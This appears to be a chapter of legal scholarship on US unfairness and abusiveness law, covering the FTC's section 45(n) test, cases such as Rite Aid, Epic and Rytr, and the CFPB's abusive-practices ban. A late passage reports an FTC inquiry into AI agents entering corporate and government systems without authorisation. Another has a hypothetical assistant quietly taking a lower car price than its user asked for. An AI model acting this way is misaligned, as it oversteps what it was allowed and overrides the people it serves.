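Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition" and chose not to define unfairness. A Senate committee feared that if it wrote twenty unfair practices into the law, people would invent others, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly. Section 5 of the FTC Act contains both bans and is therefore a general clause.

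In 1920 the Supreme Court interpreted the clause much as a German court might have. It limited unfair methods to practices that either threatened competition or were already regarded as contrary to good morals because they involved deception, bad faith, fraud or oppression. By 1934 it took a broader view. The company Keppel sold packs of inferior penny sweets, a few of which contained extra sweets or prizes, and children bought them in the hope of winning. Any competitor could have copied the scheme, but the Court still held it unfair because it exploited children, who could not protect themselves.

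In 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising and labelling, the FTC listed three factors that it considered when deciding whether a practice was unfair:

- whether the practice offends public policy, as established by statutes, the common law or otherwise;
- whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous;
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

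A practice could meet the public-policy criterion even if nobody had considered it unlawful before.

The *Sperry & Hutchinson* case made these criteria famous. The company sold trading stamps to shops, which gave them to customers as a bonus to exchange for goods. It sued businesses that let people swap or sell the stamps, and the FTC ordered it to stop suing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could consider public values beyond competition law, "like a court of equity", and quoted the three criteria in a footnote without objecting to them. But it did not uphold the order, because the FTC had based it only on harm to competition, so the Court's apparent approval of the moral criterion was a passing remark.

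### The "National Nanny"

The FTC relied heavily on that remark, according to *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* (2003) by Beales, who headed its consumer protection bureau. The agency claimed it could act if a practice met any one of the three criteria, without considering whether the practice also benefited consumers. One proposed rule would have made advertisers of non-prescription drugs use the exact words that another agency required on the labels, although the FTC had not considered whether other truthful wording harmed anyone.

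In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising directed at children. According to Beales, it argued that such advertising was "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical" and that public policy protects children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, also suggested using the agency's power over unfair practices against polluters and tax cheats. The Washington Post called the FTC the "National Nanny". Congress refused to fund the agency, which had to close for several days, and then barred it from using that power to make rules restricting children's advertising.

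The plan had some basis, because small children often don't realise that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, and the FTC had won the case about penny sweets with a similar argument. But if the agency could ban a practice just for being immoral, its power had no clear limit, and it did not have to consider what families would lose if advertisers stopped paying for children's programmes.

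On 17 December 1980 all five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed a letter to two senators, which lawyers now call the Unfairness Statement. The letter made consumer injury the main criterion for unfairness (FTC 1980). If the FTC relied heavily on a public policy, that policy had to be widely shared and come from formal sources such as statutes and judicial decisions, "rather than being ascertained from the general sense of the national values". German judges applying the decency formula look for something very like that general sense.

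The commissioners dropped immorality as an independent ground. They wrote that they had never relied on it alone and that it had proven "largely duplicative", since truly unethical conduct "will almost always injure consumers or violate public policy as well". The word "almost" matters because some unethical conduct causes no injury that the FTC recognises and violates no established policy. That conduct is part of the lawful-harm gap, and the FTC stopped trying to reach it.

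### What section 45(n) requires

In 1994 Congress wrote the new test into the FTC Act, as section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, quotes the test in full in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

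A *substantial injury* is usually a loss of money or a danger to health or safety. A small loss is enough if many people suffer it. In 1980 Orkin, a pest-control company, raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed fee for life. According to Beales, each customer paid about $7 more a year, but Orkin took in over $7.5 million. The FTC found this unfair, although Orkin had not deceived anyone when it made the contracts. A slight risk of serious harm can also be enough. International Harvester did not warn farmers that fuel could spurt from its tractors and explode. The accident rate was below 0.001 per cent, but the injuries were serious and a warning would have cost very little.

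An injury is *not reasonably avoidable* if consumers have no practical way to protect themselves. The FTC does not expect them to hire an engineer to test every toaster. As an example of an injury consumers could not reasonably avoid, it cites a seller whose staff dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. Beales gives fast food as an example of avoidable harm. Even if it does people more harm than good, they could have eaten something else, and the FTC should respect their choice.

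The FTC looks at a practice's net effect, weighing its benefits against the injury it causes. For example, a seller who leaves out technical data makes products harder to compare but may be able to charge less. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

Section 45(n) also bars the FTC from using public policy as a "primary basis" for its decision, though it may consider established policies as evidence. If many states banned the sale of fireworks to children, the FTC could cite those laws as evidence that such sales are dangerous, but it could not declare the sales unfair mainly because they violate a policy of protecting children.

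The widow's loss is clearly substantial, so her case would depend on whether she could reasonably have avoided it. She could have asked an estate agent what her house was worth, and on Beales's view the FTC should not second-guess people who had a choice. But in 1980 the commissioners wrote that they act against sellers who unreasonably take advantage of an obstacle to free decisions. They were writing about sellers, and the dealer is a buyer, but section 45(n) refers simply to consumers. Her inexperience and her deadline could well count as such an obstacle. An official would then have to decide whether the dealer took advantage of them unreasonably, which is close to what an Australian judge would ask about conscience.

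### Twelve dollars from 200,000 people

Suppose a parking app charges 200,000 customers a $12 fee without telling them, and they discover it only on their card statements. The company uses part of the money to lower prices for other drivers, who save $900,000 in total.

Injury: 200,000 × $12 = $2,400,000

Net injury: $2,400,000 − $900,000 = $1,500,000

The customers could not have avoided the fee, and the injury is much larger than the benefit, so the fee is unfair even though each customer lost only a small amount.

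Suppose the app had clearly displayed the fee before each payment, next to a button that removed it, and the same 200,000 people had paid without pressing the button. The net injury would still be $1.5 million, but those people could reasonably have avoided it, so the FTC would have no authority to declare the fee unfair.

If the fee was hidden but the other drivers saved $2.5 million, it would also pass the test, because the benefits would exceed the injury. The result would be the same if most of the people who paid were pensioners and most of those who saved were bankers. Other laws might still prohibit the fee. But an official who asked whether the company was unscrupulous would have started with the fact that it took people's money without their consent.

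### What the change gained and lost

After 1978 there were strong arguments for the cost-benefit test. Beales defends it because it stops officials from replacing consumers' choices with their own and leaves political decisions to Congress. The test also makes the FTC's reasoning easier to check. If the agency claims that a fee cost people $2.4 million, the company can dispute the figure, but it can hardly prove that it is not immoral. A company can also estimate costs and benefits before it acts.

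Cost-benefit comparisons are weaker when the harm and the benefit are of different kinds. In the tractor case, the FTC had to compare burns with the price of a warning. Beales admits that such comparisons can be difficult but thinks officials should make them openly. That is good advice, but someone still has to decide how much money a burn is worth, which is a moral decision even when expressed as a number.

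Another objection is that the test leaves out dignity and autonomy. The FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though it allowed for extreme cases such as harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. Suppose the staff of a dating site read customers' private messages aloud at office parties, and the customers never find out. The customers lose no money and suffer no distress, but the staff have wronged them. A test for unethical conduct would easily cover this.

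Around 2000 the FTC accepted that it could not require companies to adopt general policies on fair use of data because, as its lawyers later explained, companies were "just collecting" information and had not injured anyone. In 2016 it held that the exposure of patients' records was a substantial injury in itself, although its administrative judge had found no such injury. Injury can therefore be expanded to include harm to dignity, but the more it is, the more officials have to rely on the moral judgement that the test was meant to replace.

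The test can catch small harms when they add up across many people, as they did for Orkin's customers, although critics also fear that it overlooks them. It is more likely to miss harms that are small even in total or that nobody can count. For financial products, Congress later added a separate ban on *abusive* practices.

### States that kept the moral test

Many state consumer statutes have wording similar to section 5, and some state courts also borrowed the 1964 criteria. Alaska's Supreme Court, in *O'Neill Investigations*, cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1942) and quoted the three criteria from *Sperry & Hutchinson*. The National Consumer Law Center (2018) rates Alaska's ban on unfair or unconscionable acts as "strong". Hunton's *The Brief* (2025), a law firm's review of financial litigation, still lists all three criteria, including the moral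 one, in its discussion of state statutes.

North Carolina's courts also ask whether conduct is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. Sawchak (2012) complains that judges who apply this "list of adjectives" usually can't explain why conduct fits it or doesn't, so nobody can predict the result. He recommends that judges also ask whether the plaintiff could reasonably have avoided the injury. This would probably make the cases more predictable, but also make it harder for careless plaintiffs to win, even when someone had treated them disgracefully.

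State statutes matter more than they used to. Stanford Law School (2025) summarises an article by Hillel Levin, Tim Lytton and Bob Rabin on lawsuits that use these statutes against opioid addiction, gun violence, climate change and the effects of social media on young people's mental health. In *French Fries to Fossil Fuels* (2023), the Institute for Legal Reform of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls the trend "alarming". The Chamber objects that officials and private litigants use loosely defined statutes to punish conduct even if it is "otherwise lawful". That is a fair complaint about predictability, but a general clause is useful partly because it reaches otherwise lawful conduct. The lawsuits do not prove that the moral criterion matters, however, because the same statutes also ban deception.

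### How much warning a company must get

Even the cost-benefit test does not specify exactly what a company must do. Wyndham, a hotel group, argued that the FTC had never specified which computer security measures the law required. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, obtained card details from more than 619,000 customers, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, one hotel's system had "micros", the name of the system's developer, as both username and password.

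The Third Circuit ruled against Wyndham in 2015. It held that conduct can be unfair without being unscrupulous or unethical. It also held that a company has fair notice if it can foresee that a court *could* find its conduct unfair. The law can leave some cases borderline, and companies can be expected to consult it before they act. Under section 45(n), Wyndham had to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security, and after the second attack the result should have been "painfully clear". The FTC had also recommended firewalls and strong passwords in a 2007 guide. If the court had been deferring to the FTC's interpretation of the law, it might have required more precise notice.

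An order against a particular company has to be more specific than the statute. At LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, a file-sharing program on an employee's work computer exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file had spread. After LabMD refused, the security company arranged for the FTC to get the file. The agency ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

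The Eleventh Circuit set this order aside in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) because it did not prohibit any specific act. The judges imagined a hearing at which two equally qualified experts disagreed about whether a reasonable programme must include a particular measure. The court could not have used the order to decide which expert was right, yet LabMD could have faced a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day that a violation continued. The judges thought that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. A law-following AI that managed the laboratory's computers could also have carried out that order, but it would have learned little new from an order to be reasonable.

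The Eleventh Circuit also remarked that consumer injury alone does not make conduct unfair, though its decision did not depend on this point. It said the conduct must also be unfair under a well-established legal standard from a statute, the common law or the Constitution. Here, the court thought the FTC had relied on the common law of negligence, and it assumed without deciding that LabMD had been negligent. This requirement is in tension with section 45(n), which bars the FTC from using public policy as its primary basis for finding conduct unfair. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, argues that the decision adds to the confusion about the FTC's powers. If other courts adopt the requirement, the FTC will be able to address less of the lawful-harm gap, because a new kind of harm will have to resemble something the law already condemns.

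## Unfairness cases against algorithms and AI products

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices as well as unfair ones, and many of the FTC's AI cases concern only deception. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases called "Operation AI Comply". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of them involved deceptive business opportunities of a familiar kind. If a company promises that its AI will run your online shop and earn you $10,000 a month, and the shop earns nothing, the promise would be just as deceptive without the AI.

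Deception cases are of little use for studying the lawful-harm gap, because hardly any legal system lets a business lie to its customers for money. Unfairness cases are more useful, because a company can treat people unfairly without telling them anything false.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from at least October 2012 to July 2020, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. The FTC (2023) described the system in its complaint. Employees added pictures of people they suspected of theft or other misconduct to a database, which grew to include at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras filmed everyone who entered, and software compared each face with the database. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones with both pictures and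 an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a near-certain match from one that had barely passed.

The software made thousands of false matches. A picture that a shop in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. In another case, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees also stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl because of a false match.

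The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, not that the technology was unfair in itself. The company had not tested the software's accuracy, although the contract with its first supplier expressly disclaimed its accuracy. It broke its own rules on picture quality. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so the company could not work out how often the software was wrong. An internal presentation that recommended expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

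The complaint then had to cover each element of unfairness. For *substantial injury*, it alleged that employees had followed and searched innocent people, kept them from buying medicine, and accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues. False matches also exposed customers to wrongful arrest. Some of these are injuries to dignity, which the FTC had said in 1980 would not ordinarily be enough. Because the complaint combined them with lost access to medicine and the risk of arrest, the agency did not have to decide whether humiliation alone is enough.

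The FTC also alleged that the harm fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. About 80 per cent of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. In its complaint, the FTC treated the unequal harm as part of the injury, not as a separate offence of discrimination.

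The complaint stated without explanation that customers could not *reasonably avoid* the injury, but the facts it sets out support this well. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees to keep it secret. Even a sign on the door would not have helped someone who needed a prescription that evening.

The complaint denies in a single sentence that *countervailing benefits* outweigh the harm. This is less thin than it looks, because the practice in question was using the system without safeguards. The relevant benefit is therefore what Rite Aid saved by not testing the software or training its employees properly. That saving is much smaller than the benefit of catching thieves, which the system presumably sometimes did and which can lower prices. The Third Circuit's reasoning in *Wyndham* supports weighing the harm against this saving.

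Some of the safeguards would have been easy to add. According to the complaint, over 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same picture in a distant place that one person could hardly have caused both. An AI agent managing the alerts could have caught these errors by comparing times and locations.

### What Rite Aid agreed to

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. The company had to delete customers' pictures within 45 days, along with any models or algorithms it had derived from them.

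The order also covers other automated systems that use biometric information for security or surveillance. Rite Aid must test such a system under realistic conditions before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and check whether its error rate varies with race, sex, age or disability. It must review its database every month and remove any picture that has led to two or more false results. It may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

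These terms are far more precise than the "reasonably designed" programme that the Eleventh Circuit rejected in LabMD's case. An engineer could build most of them into software. But they came from negotiation, and nobody could have derived a limit of two false results from the text of section 5.

Rite Aid, which had filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2023, paid no fine, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes. In the settlement, it neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, though Progressive Grocer reports that it disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. The facts above are therefore allegations that no court has tested.

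### Fortnite's purchase button

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, settled a case about interface design. The FTC alleged that a confusing and inconsistent button layout led players to make in-game purchases with a single press, and that the company let children run up charges without parental involvement. *FTC Announces $520 Million in Penalties for Fortnite Game Maker*, a report by the privacy organisation EPIC, quotes the complaint's reference to "these unfair practices". According to the complaint, employees had raised concerns and millions of customers had complained.

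Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. A separate $275 million penalty, which news reports often add to this sum, was for breaking a rule on children's privacy.

Players who don't know that a button buys anything can't be expected to avoid the charge by not pressing it, so Epic could not have defended itself by saying that they had that choice. That argument does work for the parking app with the clearly displayed fee. The case did not depend on AI, but the same reasoning would apply if a program had chosen the layout because it brought in the most money. Section 45(n) does not require the FTC to prove that anyone intended the harm, so the program's owner would have no defence if an agent had arrived at the harmful layout by trial and error. The owner might have one under section 826 of the German Civil Code, which requires intent.

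### A tool that writes reviews

Rite Aid and Epic used their technology on their own customers, while Rytr sold a writing tool to customers who decided how to use the text. The tool offered 43 kinds of writing, including emails, blogs, song lyrics and "Testimonial & Review".

The FTC's September 2024 complaint charged Rytr with deception, on the theory that it gave its subscribers the means to deceive others. It separately charged unfairness because, the FTC said, the service was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews". According to the National Law Review, the agency argued that consumers could not avoid the harm because they could not tell a fake review from a real one. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC voted three to two to approve a final order that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

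The two dissenting commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, objected that the tool had honest uses, such as helping someone who liked a hotel but writes badly to draft a truthful review. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* quotes their other main objection, that the complaint "makes no allegation that any drafts were ever posted online". Holyoak also thought the majority had failed to weigh the tool's benefits. Ferguson, who wrote mainly about the deception charge, warned that the case could turn honest innovators into lawbreakers.

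By December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, and he and Mark Meador were its only members. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency was to review its past orders and consider changing those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the commissioners voted 2–0, with Rytr's consent, to set aside the Rytr order, the first order set aside under the plan (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The FTC found that the alleged facts did not support a violation of section 5 and that the order unduly burdened a young industry.

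The criticism of the original unfairness charge seems mostly right. Section 45(n) covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for victims, but it needed some evidence of how people used the drafts. The product would have looked like a tool for producing fake reviews if 95 per cent of subscribers had been hotel owners who posted fifty reviews of their own hotels every week, but like an ordinary writing aid if most had been guests who wanted help with their spelling.

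The FTC's reversal of its Rytr order doesn't settle whether a general-purpose tool can be unfair. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes an FTC statement that rejects condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That leaves room for a case about a tool that people demonstrably use to cause harm. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) expects the FTC to pursue those who post fake reviews instead of those who supply the tool.

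Between September 2024 and December 2025, the FTC's membership and the president's policy changed, but the wording of Section 45(n) did not, and the agency tested no new evidence at a trial. The cost-benefit test was supposed to make the agency's judgements less political, but it did not do so in this case.

### Accuracy and the states

The FTC's latest general statement on AI is about deception. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. That instruction targeted a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced.

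In a proposed policy statement published on 1 July 2026, the FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal may deceive its users. Unintended errors in the model's answers are not a violation in themselves. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026), a company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

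Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, having to comply with a state law would not excuse a company. But National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that the draft contains no formal rule on when federal law overrides state law. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) finds no serious argument for overriding state laws. Noble and Tsukayama's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) objects that the government may not decide what is true. As Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains, the statement would not be binding, but it indicates which cases the agency might bring.

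The draft is awkward for anyone who wants an AI agent to behave better than the law requires. Suppose a man asks an assistant to get the highest possible price for his old car, and the assistant quietly asks for less because the buyer seems desperate. On the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the seller by steering the assistant towards a goal the seller did not choose. The National Law Review article lists attempts to limit legal exposure as examples of steering, so developers might also have to disclose some law-following constraints. Telling users plainly about such constraints would probably solve the problem.

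### Chatbots and the AI laboratories

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an inquiry, opened that summer, into possible violations by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the inquiry to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it covers both unfair and deceptive acts.

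On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas demand documents about incidents in which AI agents entered corporate and government systems without authorisation, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The request for marketing materials suggests that deception is at least one of the FTC's theories, since the agency can compare what the companies promised with what happened.

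An unfairness case would have to identify an injury to consumers, which may be difficult where an agent broke into another company's computers but no customer lost money or private data. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so a finding of unfairness would only add a remedy, as section 826 did in the diesel cases. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when the inquiry became public.

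State officials have moved faster. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. If any of those states still uses the FTC's 1964 criteria, a court there may have to consider whether an AI company behaved unscrupulously.

### How far a settlement counts as law

The FTC has treated two kinds of conduct involving algorithms or interfaces as unfair and has not reversed itself on either: acting against people based on an untested identification system, and charging people through an interface that hid the purchase. In both cases it accused the company that used the technology and did not need to treat the software as a wrongdoer. But Rite Aid, Epic and Rytr all settled, so no judge decided whether their conduct was unfair.

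A complaint records what the agency has reason to believe. A settlement adds the company's promise to do certain things, and it binds only that company. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and a small firm like Rytr may give up a minor feature rather than fight a federal agency. The judge who signed Rite Aid's order approved an agreement between the parties without finding that the customers' stories were true.

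Regulators still use settlements to tell other companies what they expect. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a call for industry to treat the Rite Aid order as "a baseline" for algorithmic fairness programmes. Holyoak objected to this use of settlements in a footnote to her dissent in Rytr's case, quoting her earlier complaint that the FTC had asserted its power over "unfair discrimination" only in consent orders, where no court would examine the claim.

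The Third Circuit took a middle position in *Wyndham*. It thought that consent orders, which involve no admission of liability and set out future duties, were of little use to a company in learning what section 5 requires. The FTC's complaints were more useful, because a company with similar practices could learn from them that its own might fail the test. On this view, the Rite Aid complaint is good evidence that a shop with an untested facial recognition system is taking a legal risk, but the order's detailed requirements are not general law.

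A law-following AI could use complaints in the same way, as warnings to check for similar harm. Copying settlements into its list of rules would be a mistake. An agent that did so in early 2025 would have counted dedicated review-writing services as illegal, but by Christmas the FTC had decided that the case against Rytr had no legal basis.

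## The US ban on abusive financial practices

Section 45(n) lets a company profit from its customers' confusion if other people gain more than those customers lose. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 led Congress to add a ban on abusive practices in consumer finance. This ban does not depend on that comparison. The idea predates the crisis. In 2007 Sheila Bair, who headed the federal agency that insures bank deposits, told a congressional committee that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard". According to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*, she suggested adding "abusive", a more flexible standard for "some of the practices that make us all uncomfortable".

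Before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders often sold their loans to investors soon after making them, so a lender could profit from a loan the borrower would never be able to repay. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and banned unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, has a test for unfairness much like the FTC's and a separate definition of abusiveness.

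### Obscured terms and unreasonable advantage

Under section 5531(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a practice can be abusive in two ways. It can materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. Or it can take unreasonable advantage of one of three circumstances:

- the consumer does not understand the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
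- the consumer is unable to protect their own interests in selecting or using it;
- the consumer reasonably relies on the company to act in their interests.

The first kind of abuse can be crude. In a 2016 complaint, the CFPB alleged that All American Check Cashing made employees count out money on top of the receipt, or quickly remove the receipt, so that customers would not see the fee. But the CFPB does not think it has to prove an intention to hide anything, only that the practice would naturally make a term harder to understand, or actually does.

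The second kind is closer to the equitable doctrine on exploiting weakness, but covers more people. Under the CFPB's 2023 reading, a consumer may be unable to protect her interests simply because the company is the only provider or its terms are not negotiable. Her lack of understanding does not have to be reasonable or caused by the company, and it can count even if other customers understood.

The company must still have taken *unreasonable* advantage. The CFPB relied partly on a dictionary, which defines "unreasonable" as "exceeding the bounds of reason or moderation". The Bureau's examples are more useful than this definition, which will not settle many disputes. It wrote that serving people without money is not abusive in itself, which partly answers Leff's question about whether a shop should refuse credit to the poor. But using their lack of money against them may be abusive. In 2014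 the Bureau found that ACE Cash Express, a payday lender, had created a false sense of urgency to push borrowers who could not repay one loan into taking out another, with new fees.

Reliance matters most when a company claims to be on the customer's side. SettleIT told people in debt that it would work only in their interests, but according to the CFPB's 2021 complaint, it prioritized settling debts owed to its affiliated lenders. A company whose AI assistant helps people choose a loan could have the same problem if it let lenders pay for higher placement in the assistant's recommendations.

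The ban does not apply to the dealer who wants the widow's house, because he supplies no financial product. It would apply to a lender who offered to advance her the nursing home's deposit by Friday, with the house as security. If she could not understand the terms and had no time to compare offers, and the lender used this to charge her three times the usual price, he would probably be taking unreasonable advantage of her.

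### A fee that is abusive but not unfair

Suppose a bank approves a customer's card payment when she has enough money in her account, but charges her $36 if her balance has fallen below zero when the payment settles two days later. The bank's leaflet describes the fee accurately, but the bank's own survey finds that most people who pay it thought approval meant there would be no charge. In one year, 50,000 customers pay the fee once each. The bank uses the income to abolish an account charge, which saves 400,000 other customers $5 each.

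Injury: 50,000 × $36 = $1,800,000

Benefit: 400,000 × $5 = $2,000,000

The benefit is larger than the injury, so the fee is not unfair. Even without the savings, it would probably not be unfair if an official thought customers could have avoided it by reading the leaflet.

To decide whether the fee is abusive, the CFPB could ask whether the bank would still have earned the money if its customers had understood the fee. If most of them would have kept a few more dollars in their accounts to avoid it, nearly all of the $1.8 million depends on their misunderstanding. The CFPB would not need to prove substantial injury separately or weigh costs against benefits, and the bank could not defend the fee by showing that it was generous to other customers.

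The Bureau has brought a case much like this. In September 2022 it found that Regions Bank had collected at least $141 million in overdraft fees that many customers did not expect, because the bank processed transactions in a complex and counter-intuitive way. The Bureau applied a similar comparison to JPay, which provided prepaid cards to people leaving prison or jail. Before the cards, people had received their own money as cash or a cheque, free of charge. JPay charged fees on the cards, and because its exclusive contract left people no choice of provider, the Bureau counted the entire fee as an unreasonable advantage.

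The ban on abusive practices also differs from the ban on unfair ones when customers may have lost nothing. In 2016 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had opened deposit accounts without customers' permission. It said those customers could not protect their interests, including their interest in having an account opened only with their agreement. An unwanted account may cost its owner nothing, but opening one still wrongs her. To find the same practice unfair, the FTC would first have to find a substantial injury.

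But officials who enforce the abusiveness standard still have to weigh harms against benefits to some extent. Someone who values free accounts may think the $36 fee is a reasonable way to pay for them. The Bureau accepts that harm can support a finding of abusiveness, but officials do not have to put a figure on it, which makes their reasoning harder for the bank to check.

### What two courts decided

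The CFPB sued ITT, a company that ran for-profit colleges, over how it arranged loans for its students. The Bureau alleged that ITT guided students into temporary loans they could not repay, then coerced them into financially irresponsible longer-term loans when the temporary ones came due.

In 2015 a federal court in Indiana refused to dismiss the claim. It held that consumers can be unable to protect their interests even if they could do so in theory, because the test depends on how much stronger the other side is. It also thought students could reasonably have relied on the college's financial-aid staff. Because the case had not gone to trial, the court decided only that the alleged facts could amount to abuse, not that they were true.

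A case against Nationwide Biweekly Administration did go to trial. Nationwide sold homeowners an "Interest Minimizer" programme. As Williams Mullen's *The CFPB’s Abusiveness Claim Against Nationwide* (2017) explains, customers typically sent the company half of their monthly mortgage payment every two weeks, and Nationwide passed the money on to the lender. Since a year has 26 such periods, they ended up making one extra monthly payment a year. For a homeowner who owes $1,200 a month, the sums are:

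Usual payments: 12 × $1,200 = $14,400

Under the programme: 26 × $600 = $15,600

The extra $1,200 a year reduces the debt, and so the interest. But Nationwide charged a setup fee of up to $995. At a mortgage rate of 4 per cent, the interest saved takes about six years to cover that fee, even without other charges. Many homeowners could have got the same benefit free by paying their lender another $100 a month. The Bureau based its abusiveness claim on customers' failure to understand how long they had to stay in the programme before it saved them anything.

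According to the CFPB's *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc., Loan Payment Administration LLC, and Daniel S. Lipsky*, the trial court found in September 2017 that the defendants had engaged in deceptive and abusive conduct. But the court denied the Bureau most of the money it sought. Courthouse News reports that Nationwide had charged 126,500 borrowers $73.9 million in setup fees between 2011 and 2015, and that the judge refused to order the company to refund the fees and let its founder, Daniel Lipsky, keep $33 million in profits. The final judgment in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. et al*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, imposed a civil penalty of $7.93 million, about 11 per cent of the setup fees.

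The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this judgment in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB’s $8 Million Judgment in Mortgage Servicing Case Upheld* (2025) describes it as a false advertising case, because Nationwide had told customers that their average monthly payments would fall immediately. Since Nationwide also misled people, the case is poor evidence of how much the ban on abuse adds to the ban on deception.

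This overlap is common. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2020) counted 32 enforcement actions in which the Bureau had alleged abuse. In 30 of them, it had also alleged unfairness or deception, often based on the same conduct. By April 2023, there had been 43 abusiveness cases, according to JD Supra.

### Four policies on one definition

In its 2020 statement, issued during Donald Trump's first presidency, the Bureau argued that uncertainty about the word "abusive" could stop companies from offering lawful products that would benefit people. Most of the eight experts who discussed the question at a 2019 symposium had wanted the Bureau to clarify the standard. A credit card issuer had complained that the definition "chills beneficial innovation".

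The CFPB therefore announced three principles. It would focus on conduct that harmed consumers more than it benefited them. It would generally avoid alleging abuse alongside unfairness or deception on nearly the same facts. And it would generally not seek certain kinds of payment, such as civil penalties, from companies that had tried in good faith to comply.

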